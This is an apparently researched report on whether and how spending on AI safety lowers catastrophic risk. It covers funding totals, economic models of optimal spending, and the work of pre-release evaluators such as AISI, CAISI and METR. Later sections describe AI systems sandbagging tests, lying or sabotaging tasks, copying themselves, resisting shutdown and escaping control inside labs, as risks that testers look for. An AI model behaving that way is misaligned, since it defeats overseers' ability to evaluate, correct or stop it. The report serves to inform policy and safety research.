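# How spending on AI safety could lower catastrophic risk: the channels and the evidence for each

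## What AI safety spending is, and the steps from money to lower risk

AI safety spending is the money that governments, philanthropies and AI companies spend on work meant to keep AI from causing serious harm. It pays for teams that test new models before release, research into how models work and how to make them reliable, courses for new researchers, public campaigns and policy work. Much of it is meant to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes or enables mass death, lasting loss of human control, or harm of similar scale. Work on biased hiring software or on chatbots for children is often called AI safety too, but it deals with harms that people can already observe and count.

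Catastrophic risk takes two main forms. In misuse, people use AI to do harm; a model could help a small group make a pathogen or break into a power grid. In loss of control, an AI system acts against the wishes of its makers and users, and they cannot stop it or undo what it does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works on both. Its researchers measure how far AI systems can assist cyberattacks and how well safeguards (measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous actions) withstand attempts to get round them. They also study whether AI systems behave as intended and how well those systems can copy themselves, manipulate people or evade control.

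Both forms were in the news in late 2026. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted in a cyberattack on the country's work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This was misuse on a scale far below catastrophe. The newspaper also reported AISI's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

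The distinction matters for funding decisions because a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does little to reduce the risk from a model that pursues its own goals.

### Who pays, and how much

Governments fund AI safety largely through AI safety institutes. AISI has £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for it in October, but this is a one-off sum and can't simply be added to the yearly figure. The same package put £165 million into biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Whether this counts as AI safety spending depends on the definition, because the laboratory might limit the damage from a misused model but would not change the model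 itself.

The American counterpart is much smaller. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), signed by members of Congress, says that Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), $10 million for fiscal 2026. The official wording is "up to" $10 million, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives a starting point of $11.0 million and a request of $28.0 million for fiscal 2027. Congress has not settled that request, and the stopgap law that funds agencies in the meantime expires on 11 December 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI has no permanent leader, and its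 new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most budget documents use the old one.

Philanthropy now outspends both institutes by a wide margin. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

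Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Other large grants cover several years, so the amount committed in one year is a poor guide to how much work is done that year. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three.

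Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen philanthropic funders whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, against roughly $570 million for 2025. The 2026 total is uncertain, partly because funders give to one another and some money is counted twice. The $250 million entry for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is an estimate, and the foundation has not yet published a list of its grants in this area. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has taken down the page on which it set itself a target of $200 million. The 2025 total is also uncertain, because Manifund counts $409 million from Coefficient Giving by adding up two of its public funds, while Coefficient itself counts $351 million. Some pledges cover much more than AI, such as the Hewlett Foundation's (2026) promise of $100 million through 2031, which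 also funds work on biotechnology and quantum computing.

Company spending is the hardest to count. Companies' gifts to outsiders are public and mostly small. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, an AISI-led fund that then had over £27 million for some 60 research projects. Mercor, which sells AI training data, has promised $5 million for safety research. Manifund notes that the chipmaker Nvidia has pledged much more, in the form of computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for research in the UK. Providing that computing power may cost Nvidia less than its stated value.

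Companies probably spend more on their own safety teams than most of these gifts provide, but they seldom publish comparable figures. Outsiders can estimate staff costs by guessing the number of safety staff and their pay, but that leaves out computing power, which may cost more. Some spending is also hard to classify because it serves both safety and business. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a safeguard, but it also helps make a product that businesses will buy. Preventing theft of a model protects both the public and the company's trade secrets. Claims about the ratio of safety spending to other AI spending are uncertain for all these reasons.

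### Five steps from money to risk

Money can lower catastrophic risk only indirectly. It pays for an activity that produces a finding or a trained person, which changes someone's decision, and that decision changes the risk. For example, a company might delay a model or repair a safeguard, or a government might require a test. A channel is a route by which money changes decisions and, through them, the risk. Channels differ in whose decisions they are meant to change and at which step they tend to fail.

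The path from money to lower risk sometimes breaks at an early step. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time limits its growth more than money does, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Extra money then goes unspent until someone is available to use it.

Later steps depend on whether findings reach people who can act on them. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so whatever its staff learn about a model no longer reaches the public or rival developers. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials there could alter or mute the centre's findings, so that decisions would no longer reflect what its staff found. Others expect the arrangement to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which might give its findings more influence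 on decisions.

Suppose a philanthropy gives $10 million to a team to build a test of whether a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen. All the numbers in the table are invented to show how the steps combine.

| Link | Chance that it holds | Chance for the whole chain if this link alone were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Money to activity: the team hires its staff and runs the test | 90% | 3.0% |
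| Activity to finding: the test reveals a real danger that nobody had noticed | 50% | 5.4% |
| Finding to decision: the company adds a safeguard because of the finding | 10% | 27% |
| Decision to risk: the safeguard keeps the help from people who would use it | 60% | 4.5% |

Each figure is the chance that a link holds if all the links above it have held, so multiplying them gives the chance that the whole chain holds: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent.

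The third link limits the chain most, because even if the other three were certain, the chain would hold only one time in ten. Doubling the probability of any link would double the product, but a link at 90 per cent cannot double, while the third, at 10 per cent, could rise tenfold. A funder who believed these numbers would gain little from a better test and much more from an agreement that bound the company in advance to act on the result.

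A grant with a low chance of success can still be worth making. If success would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected reduction from this grant is 27 in a million. Whether that is worth $10 million depends on the value one puts on avoiding the catastrophe (the economist Charles Jones has built a model for such questions). A funder with $1 billion could also make a hundred grants like this one. If each succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 94 per cent. They probably would not be independent, though. If the third link is weak because the company ignores outside findings, all hundred grants would fail for that reason.

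The multiplication also leaves out any harm that failure could do. A test that misses the danger may give the company false confidence and lead it to release the model. If that happened more than 2.7 per cent of the time, and did as much harm as success does good, the grant would raise the risk overall.

### Compared with what?

Every step from money to lower risk can succeed and the spending can still make no difference, if the same thing would have happened without it. The counterfactual effect of spending is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose, in the invented example, that there was an 80 per cent chance that the company would have built an equally good test itself, in time and with the same result. Then the grant is responsible for only a fifth of the benefit, and the 2.7 per cent falls to about 0.5 per cent. Displacement occurs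 when outside money pays for safety work that a company or government would have paid for anyway. If the company's own test would have arrived only six months after the model's release, the grant still provided six months of protection.

The same reasoning applies to people. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, so an organisation of this size would probably not exist without the grant. But AISI's website lists Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, as that institute's chief scientist, and he would very likely have continued safety research without the $160 million. The grant's effect should therefore be judged by comparing what Resolution's staff achieve together with what they would have achieved separately in their old jobs. Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders of new organisations among the staff of frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable general-purpose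 models). If such a founder already worked on safety, the calculation should include the safety work the company loses.

Estimating the effect of spending requires a stand-in for what would have happened without it, since nobody can observe that directly. Grant rounds sometimes produce a comparison group by accident. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, an initiative under Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them and 33 received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects went unfunded. Tracking those projects alongside the funded ones would give some idea of what the grants added, though the two groups may differ in ways that the reviewers could see and a later analyst cannot.

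No such comparison will work for the catastrophe itself. Imagine, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 1 per cent a year and that safety spending halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 95 per cent with the spending and 90 per cent without it. Someone who began 50 per cent confident that the spending worked should be only about 51 per cent confident after ten such years. Reaching odds of twenty to one this way would take nearly 600 years without a catastrophe, with the risk and the technology unchanged throughout. A catastrophe would be weak evidence too, because one could happen even if the spending had halved the risk. We also cannot observe a second world in which the money went unspent.

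### A ladder of evidence

The evidence has to come from events that happen more often than catastrophes and earlier in the steps from money to lower risk. It helps to sort these events into four ordered levels.

Dollar totals measure only the first step, spending. Coefficient Giving calls its own figures a proxy for the supply of opportunities it finds worth backing. The second step is activity, such as an institute hiring staff, a funder making grants, or a team running tests. AISI's 100 technical staff and the Alignment Project's 60 projects are examples. The third step is output, such as a published finding, a working tool, or a trained person in a relevant job.

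The third rung is a changed decision, such as a company holding back a model or repairing a safeguard, or a legislature passing a rule, with some record connecting the choice to the output. The top rung is changed exposure to harm. For example, fewer people can get dangerous help from the models in use, or an attacker needs weeks instead of hours to defeat a safeguard. Nobody can measure catastrophic risk directly, so exposure has to stand in for it. Counts of smaller incidents, like the attack on the British ministry, are an unreliable substitute because they go up when more people use AI and when investigators get better at noticing its use. A defence that stops common attacks may also do nothing against the rare one that matters most.

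Evidence on a higher rung does not necessarily give stronger support for a counterfactual claim. A company's statement that an outside test led it to postpone a launch is on the third rung, but the launch might have been delayed anyway. A training course that chose its students by lottery from qualified applicants could provide convincing evidence that it put more people into safety jobs. That evidence would still be on the second rung, and it would not show what those people went on to change.

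## How economists estimate what safety spending is worth

Nobody has measured how much risk a million dollars of safety work removes, so economists make an assumption about how well spending works. They then put a value on avoiding the catastrophe and calculate the best amount to spend.

Economists can estimate what AI safety spending is worth with a figure used for ordinary safety rules. American regulators count a benefit of about $10 million, called the value of a statistical life, for each death they expect a rule to prevent. The figure reflects how much people would pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this figure to AI. Someone who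 faces a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would pay 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000, to avoid it. That is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States, which is about $85,000.

Jones also cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by cutting back economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He doesn't rely on the comparison, because nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount.

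### Jones's model, step by step

In the model, one representative person has an income y, spends x of it on reducing AI risk and consumes the rest, c. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years. Anyone who survives it has a remaining life worth V, which a factor β discounts because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

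Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c now, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction when spending is x. Everything the model assumes about safety work sits in that risk function:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 · exp(−αNx)

With no spending, the risk is δ0. Spending can remove only a share φ of it, so (1 − φ)δ0 remains however much people spend. N people each spend x, so total spending is Nx. The term exp(−αNx) equals 1 when spending is zero and shrinks towards zero as spending grows, at a rate set by α. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. Since α is hard to picture, Jones derives it from ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. The formula is αN = −T · ln(1 − ξ).

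| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ0 | Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| φ | Share of that risk that money could remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| v | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

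In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of a 1 per cent risk. Spending a year's GDP removes half of that removable portion, so the risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, the example Jones used on his slides in August 2025. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 per cent, and no amount would lower it below 0.5 per cent.

Spending is at its best level when the last dollar does as much good in either use. Economists call this the first-order condition:

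u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

The left side is the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. In terms of shares of income, the condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on safety and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent.

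Jones first fills this in with numbers that he regards as low. He supposes that 1 per cent more spending would cut the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level, so η is 0.01. He sets the risk at 1 per cent. The value of life is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. Multiplying the three (0.01 × 1% × 180) gives 1.8 per cent, and Jones concludes that it could be best to spend at least 1.8 per cent of GDP.

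Solving the full model at the baseline values gives a much larger figure, 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3 per cent. Giving some weight to a future population as large as today's raises it to 29.5 per cent.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also drew all five at random from the ranges in the table 10 million times and solved the model for each draw. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the draws and zero in 33 per cent. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, which happens when the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

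In an interview with his business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), Jones said the right amount of safety spending is at least 1 per cent of American GDP, which is over $310 billion a year. Manifund's list of philanthropic funders totals $1.85 billion for 2026, about one-170th of that amount.

### The number that nobody has measured

Jones chose 0.5 as a baseline for ξ without an experiment or data set behind it, and let the simulations range over nearly every possible value. In the slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put two question marks over the step that sets η at 0.01, but otherwise praised the paper for taking on an important question despite the lack of data.

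Changing ξ while leaving the other baseline values alone gives these results in Jones's model:

| ξ | What a year's GDP does to a 1% risk | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | cuts it to 0.95% | 0 |
| 0.2 | cuts it to 0.90% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | cuts it to 0.75% | 15.8% |
| 0.8 | cuts it to 0.60% | 12.5% |

The best amount falls again at the bottom of the table because very effective spending removes most of the risk for less money. Near the top, a small change in effectiveness makes an enormous difference. The equation gives zero for any ξ below about 0.15. The best amount is nothing if a year's GDP would bring the risk down to 0.93 per cent, but over $2 trillion a year if it would bring the risk down to 0.90 per cent. No one can forecast the effect of safety research that precisely, especially at a scale thousands of times larger than anything yet tried.

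The simulations don't remove this problem. They assume that a ξ between 0.8 and 0.9 is as likely as one between 0 and 0.1, and the 8.1 per cent average depends on that assumption. The best amount is zero in one-third of draws, but that share also depends on the assumed inputs, so it isn't the probability that safety spending is worthless. The risk function also assumes that spending can only lower risk. It therefore leaves out spending that does harm, for instance through capability spillover, the gain in AI capability that safety work produces as a side effect.

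The baseline also fails a comparison with the benefit that regulators count for each death prevented. Spending $85,000 per person to cut each person's risk by a quarter of a percentage point costs $34 million per American death prevented, more than three times that benefit. The first dollars reduce risk the most, because the curve is steepest at the start, but even they cost about $25 million per death prevented, so the best amount to spend would be zero if only American lives counted.

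The trouble appears to come from inconsistent units. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the cost side treats ten years' income as one unit, so a year's GDP counts as a tenth. The value side values life at 180 single years of consumption, when the matching figure would be 18 ten-year units. As a result, people spend 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years, about 1.6 years' GDP in all, to remove two-thirds of a risk, even though Jones values removing all of it at 0.6 of a year's GDP. The August slides contain the same figures.

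With matching units, the best amount to spend at the baseline is zero, and the lower bound falls from 1.8 per cent of GDP to about 0.18 per cent a year. Current budgets still fall short of that lower bound, since 0.18 per cent of American GDP is some $56 billion, thirty times the philanthropic total. If the risk δ0 is higher, at 5 per cent, the best amount in the corrected model is about 8 per cent of GDP a year.

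An estimate of 5 per cent is not extreme. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. But the survey estimates are also uncertain. Lashkari lists overconfidence and the framing of questions among the reasons to doubt them, and quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of the questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective.

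Lashkari also doubts that spending on safety can be separated from decisions about AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how fast companies build AI. If the remedy includes slower development, the benefits people lose by waiting should be counted against it, and Jones's x leaves them out.

### Paying for a guarantee

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) estimate how much people would give up to eliminate the risk entirely, without estimating how well safety spending works. For a 10 per cent chance of extinction at the moment AI takes control, their estimate is 87.5 per cent of all consumption, every year for ever.

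That figure assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. In this case the share of consumption people would keep is

exp(−p × (ln C + g/ρ))

where p is the chance of extinction, C is today's consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, g is the growth rate that AI would bring, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. With growth of 30 per cent a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent, g/ρ is 10. The published results imply that ln C is about 10.8. The exponent is then 0.1 × 20.8, or about 2.08, and people would keep 12.5 per cent of their consumption.

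Almost half of that exponent comes from assuming that a safe AI would deliver 30 per cent growth forever. The rest comes from an ln C of 10.8, which is odd because it implies that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to stay alive. If the multiple were 50, they would give up 75 per cent instead of 87.5 per cent. That is still very high, which suggests that most people who accept the framework would pay a great deal for certainty.

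No one can buy guaranteed safety, though. Growiec and Prettner have no counterpart to Jones's risk function, so their result is the value of eliminating the risk completely, which is an upper limit on what safety spending could be worth. They call current underinvestment "colossal", but that conclusion also depends on whether more money would buy more safety, which their model doesn't address.

When people care less about getting richer, the result becomes an argument about whether to build the technology at all. With the degree of risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, a planner acting for humanity would accept AI that brought 30 per cent growth only if the extinction risk was at most 0.28 per cent. Few of the published guesses they collect are that low. They range from under 0.01 per cent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to over 95 per cent, from Eliezer Yudkowsky,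 a longtime writer on AI risk.

### Moving computing power into safety research

Companies can divert computing power, as well as money, to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single company that initially devotes 45 per cent of its computing power to customers, 50 per cent to research that makes models more capable, and 5 per cent to research that makes them safer. The scenario lasts 18 months, from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, and the danger is a permanent loss of human control.

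Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that cuts all later danger in proportion. Half of the normal learning happens even without dedicated computing power, for example from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power, s, so the speed of learning relative to normal is ½ + ½√(s/5%). Raising the share from 5 to 14.8 per cent nearly triples the computing power for safety but speeds up learning by only 36 per cent.

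In the model, this is enough to lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 58. If the company puts more than a third of its computing power into safety at the start and tapers off later, the probability falls to 51 per cent. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. Customers also lose less service when the work is done early, because the company's models and its stock of chips are still small. When the starting probability is 25 per cent, the front-loaded plan lowers it to 14. Under this plan, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of average service. Giving up more service reduces the risk further, but with diminishing returns. Tripling the loss lowers the probability from 51 per cent to 36, and doubling it again lowers the probability to 30.

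As Gan states, these are scenario results, not estimates of real probabilities. The 75 per cent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also judged that a more cautious regime would lower it to 40 per cent. Gan interprets the cautious regime as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match that drop. A year of ordinary safety work then cuts all later danger by about 64 per cent, so it is unsurprising that more research helps in these scenarios.

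Assuming safety research works, the model can help a company decide when to do it. A company that shares the model's assumptions should shift computing power to safety research early, because the same sacrifice by customers then yields another seven percentage points. This advantage shrinks if safety research becomes much more productive as AI models improve, which is plausible when those models do part of the research.

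### Asking experts instead

If nobody can measure the effect of safety work on risk, one substitute is to ask experts. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that AI companies could take. The experts said whether they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

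Experts most often agreed that three of the 27 measures would work. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 per cent said this of reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, 70 to 86 per cent of assessing risks before a model's release, and 62 to 87 per cent of audits by outsiders before release. At least 91 per cent thought each measure technically feasible.

So much approval makes the survey a weak guide to spending. An expert who thinks audits would cut a risk by 2% and one who thinks they would cut it by 50% can both tick "agree". The survey also didn't cover what the measures cost, and a funder needs both the risk reduction and the cost to work out anything like Jones's ξ. The four risks in the survey didn't include loss of control, which is the danger that Gan's model and much of the philanthropic funding address.

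The questions also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would oversee it. The experts therefore judged the last step in the chain from money to risk assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. This assumption matters a great deal in the invented example of the pathogen test, where the step most likely to fail was getting the company to act. Only 7.9 per cent of the sample, about six people, came from industry, where people would know most about how well companies carry out such measures.

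### What else the money could buy

A government that believed Jones's original numbers would have been spending heavily on other threats to humanity for decades. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) checks this against spending on asteroid defence in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on his paper. She estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, a period that included a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path. For her calculation, she deliberately uses a higher figure of $3 billion and guesses that the programme halved the danger. Over ten years, that would lower the chance of an impact that destroys the country by 1.2 in 100,000, which is about 4,000 expected American lives saved at $0.75 million each.

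Jones's calculation values the same lives at $7.5 million each, so the government spent as if they were worth a tenth of that. Chevalier offers two explanations. People may not regard extinction as equal to the sum of the individual deaths. Or they may care a great deal but have trouble judging tiny probabilities, and so put little pressure on politicians. She finds the second problem especially serious for AI, where the probability is in dispute.

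By her figures, asteroid defence is also cheap compared with the $25 million per American life that Jones's baseline implies for the first dollars spent on AI safety. This is partly because engineers could test the method on a harmless asteroid and see whether it moved.

Safety spending looks worse when compared with ordinary health care in poor countries. Suppose, for illustration, that a health charity can save a life for $5,000. In Jones's baseline, safety spending costs $25 million per expected life saved, counting only Americans. Extinction would kill some eight billion people, so counting everyone lowers that cost to about $1 million. The charity would still save about 200 times as many expected lives per dollar.

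Defenders of safety spending can answer that Jones's curve is too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, because he fitted it to the effect of a whole year's GDP. His lower-bound calculation assumes that the first dollars reduce risk by much more. Suppose the world now spends $2 billion a year on reducing AI risk and doubles this for ten years. With an η of 0.01, a 1 per cent risk falls by about 0.007 percentage points, which saves a life for every $36,000 or so. If the risk is 10 per cent, the cost drops to $3,600 per life, less than the charity's. Two assumptions in the same paper therefore lead to estimates for today's funders that differ by a factor of about thirty.

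Some defenders of safety spending also count the people who would live in later centuries. On that view, almost any reduction in extinction risk outweighs almost any number of lives saved now. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think this argument goes too far, because governments that followed it would reduce the risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They also think democratic governments can't adopt it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied to the present generation, already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

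Governments usually weigh safety research against safer roads and cleaner air for their own citizens, on which they may spend up to $10 million per life saved, rather than against malaria nets, as philanthropists do. If a government counts only its own citizens, the case for spending is weaker than it is for the world as a whole, because most of the lives protected are abroad. Chevalier expects some countries to leave the spending to others for this reason. She finds that countries other than the United States and those in Europe spend almost nothing on protection against asteroids.

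Funders also have to choose which defences against AI risks to pay for. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), call societal resilience the most neglected of these defences. They expect AI to be transformative, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on gains in capability. If they are right, society has time to strengthen its defences. Bommasani also co-wrote the expert survey, whose 27 measures were all for AI companies to carry out.

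Resilience has an advantage that is missing from all of the economic models. Faster vaccine production or a power grid that recovers quickly is also useful in natural pandemics and storms, so the money isn't wasted if an AI catastrophe never happens. Resilience also reduces the harm from AI systems that no safety team has tested, including those of careless companies and hostile states.

The usual reply is that resilience protects better against misuse than against loss of control. A society can recover from a cyberattack or an epidemic, but it may get no chance to recover from a system that resists being switched off and is more capable than the people trying to stop it. This reply is strongest for sudden takeovers. A system with a smaller advantage would still have to act through computer networks, laboratories and bank accounts, and better defences there would slow it down.

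## Evaluations: finding dangers in time to change a decision

The best way to divide money between resilience, safety research and other defences depends on what AI models can do. Testers try to find this out through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Because an evaluation doesn't make the model itself any safer, it lowers catastrophic risk only if someone uses the result in time to delay the model, restrict its use or protect the people it could harm.

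### From a threat to a decision

Testers start by choosing a threat, such as AI that automates AI research. A company whose models design their own successors might advance faster than its staff could check for dangers. Testers can't stage that outcome, so they pick tasks that a model would have to master first. In September 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies how far AI systems can act on their own, published its pre-release assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. The tasks included an open-ended research project with a written report and a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

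Testers next draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model may fail a task that it could do with a tool, a clearer instruction or more time. Testers supply software tools, reword the instructions and allow many attempts, because a criminal gang or a hostile government would do the same.

Someone must then compare the score with a threshold. For biological threats the usual measure is uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can achieve. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with the model or with an ordinary search engine, and give both groups the same harmless stand-in tasks. If 30 per cent succeed with the model and 20 per cent without it (invented numbers), the uplift is ten percentage points. The trial can't determine how much uplift is too much. Companies set that threshold in their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that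 tie capabilities to protections, and they can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

Finally, the testers report to someone who can act. A company can delay a model's release, offer it only to vetted customers or add safeguards. A government often has less power over the model, but it can warn hospitals and power companies and help them fix weaknesses in their software before attackers find them.

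The time available for such repairs is short. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run the model and nobody can recall it. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. So when a test reveals a new hacking ability in a closed model, defenders have roughly half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. Safeguards on the closed model don't lengthen that period. AISI measured the gap only for cyber abilities, and it may be longer or shorter for biology.

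### Testing how a model behaves

A model may be able to do harm but have no tendency to do it, so testers also look for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that the model's makers or users don't intend. They put the model in an invented situation where lying, cheating or sabotage would help it finish a task, and count how often it does so. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, wrote that the institute had expanded its alignment tests and built a benchmark for early signs that models can copy themselves. Its researchers were also experimenting with ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

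Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model sabotages one task in every 10,000. Testers who watch it do 1,000 tasks have a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials with no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 clean trials, that limit is 0.3 per cent. If a company's staff give the model a million tasks a day, there could still be up to 3,000 acts of sabotage daily.

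More trials would tighten the limit, but only if the test tasks resemble real work. A model that behaves well in 100,000 invented office emergencies could still behave badly while writing code for its successor.

### Who does the testing, and on whose terms

AISI is the best-funded government tester. Beaumont reported that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of 2025. It also gives away its testing software, including the Inspect toolkit, which companies, universities and other governments use. Money clearly paid for this work, and few other bodies could have done it with as much access to unreleased models.

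That access depends on goodwill, since AISI has no power to compel a company to hand over a model. It works with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere under voluntary agreements between those companies and the British government. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two versions of GPT-6. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Politico, and neither company had confirmed it. But a senior American official defended the request and told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". It was also the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI, a problem that more money for the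 institute would not have solved.

In the United States, CAISI has tested models since 2024. That year, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. A second scheme began in June 2026 under Executive Order 14409, which puts national security agencies in charge. They are building a classified test of models' cyber abilities. If a model passes a secret threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the model is first released to "trusted partners". These are companies given early access, such as operators of critical infrastructure. A developer can refuse to take part.

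The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for this test and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outsider with the right expertise to catch a mistake, and that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The federation proposes that government-sponsored research centres such as MITRE act as independent assessors, since they already hold security clearances and don't depend on AI companies for money. But an extra assessor would use up part of a 30-day window, and secrecy has some advantages, since companies can't train a model to do well on tests they have never seen. A more basic limit is that the scheme covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or one that resisted human control, could fall below the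 threshold.

Nonprofits do some of the closest work inside AI companies. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) would escape control inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). Redwood Research has also lent its chief scientist to an investigation at OpenAI.

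METR assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 without pay, which removes one obvious reason to please the company, but it still depended on Anthropic for most of its information. Its main evidence was Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, to complement this material.

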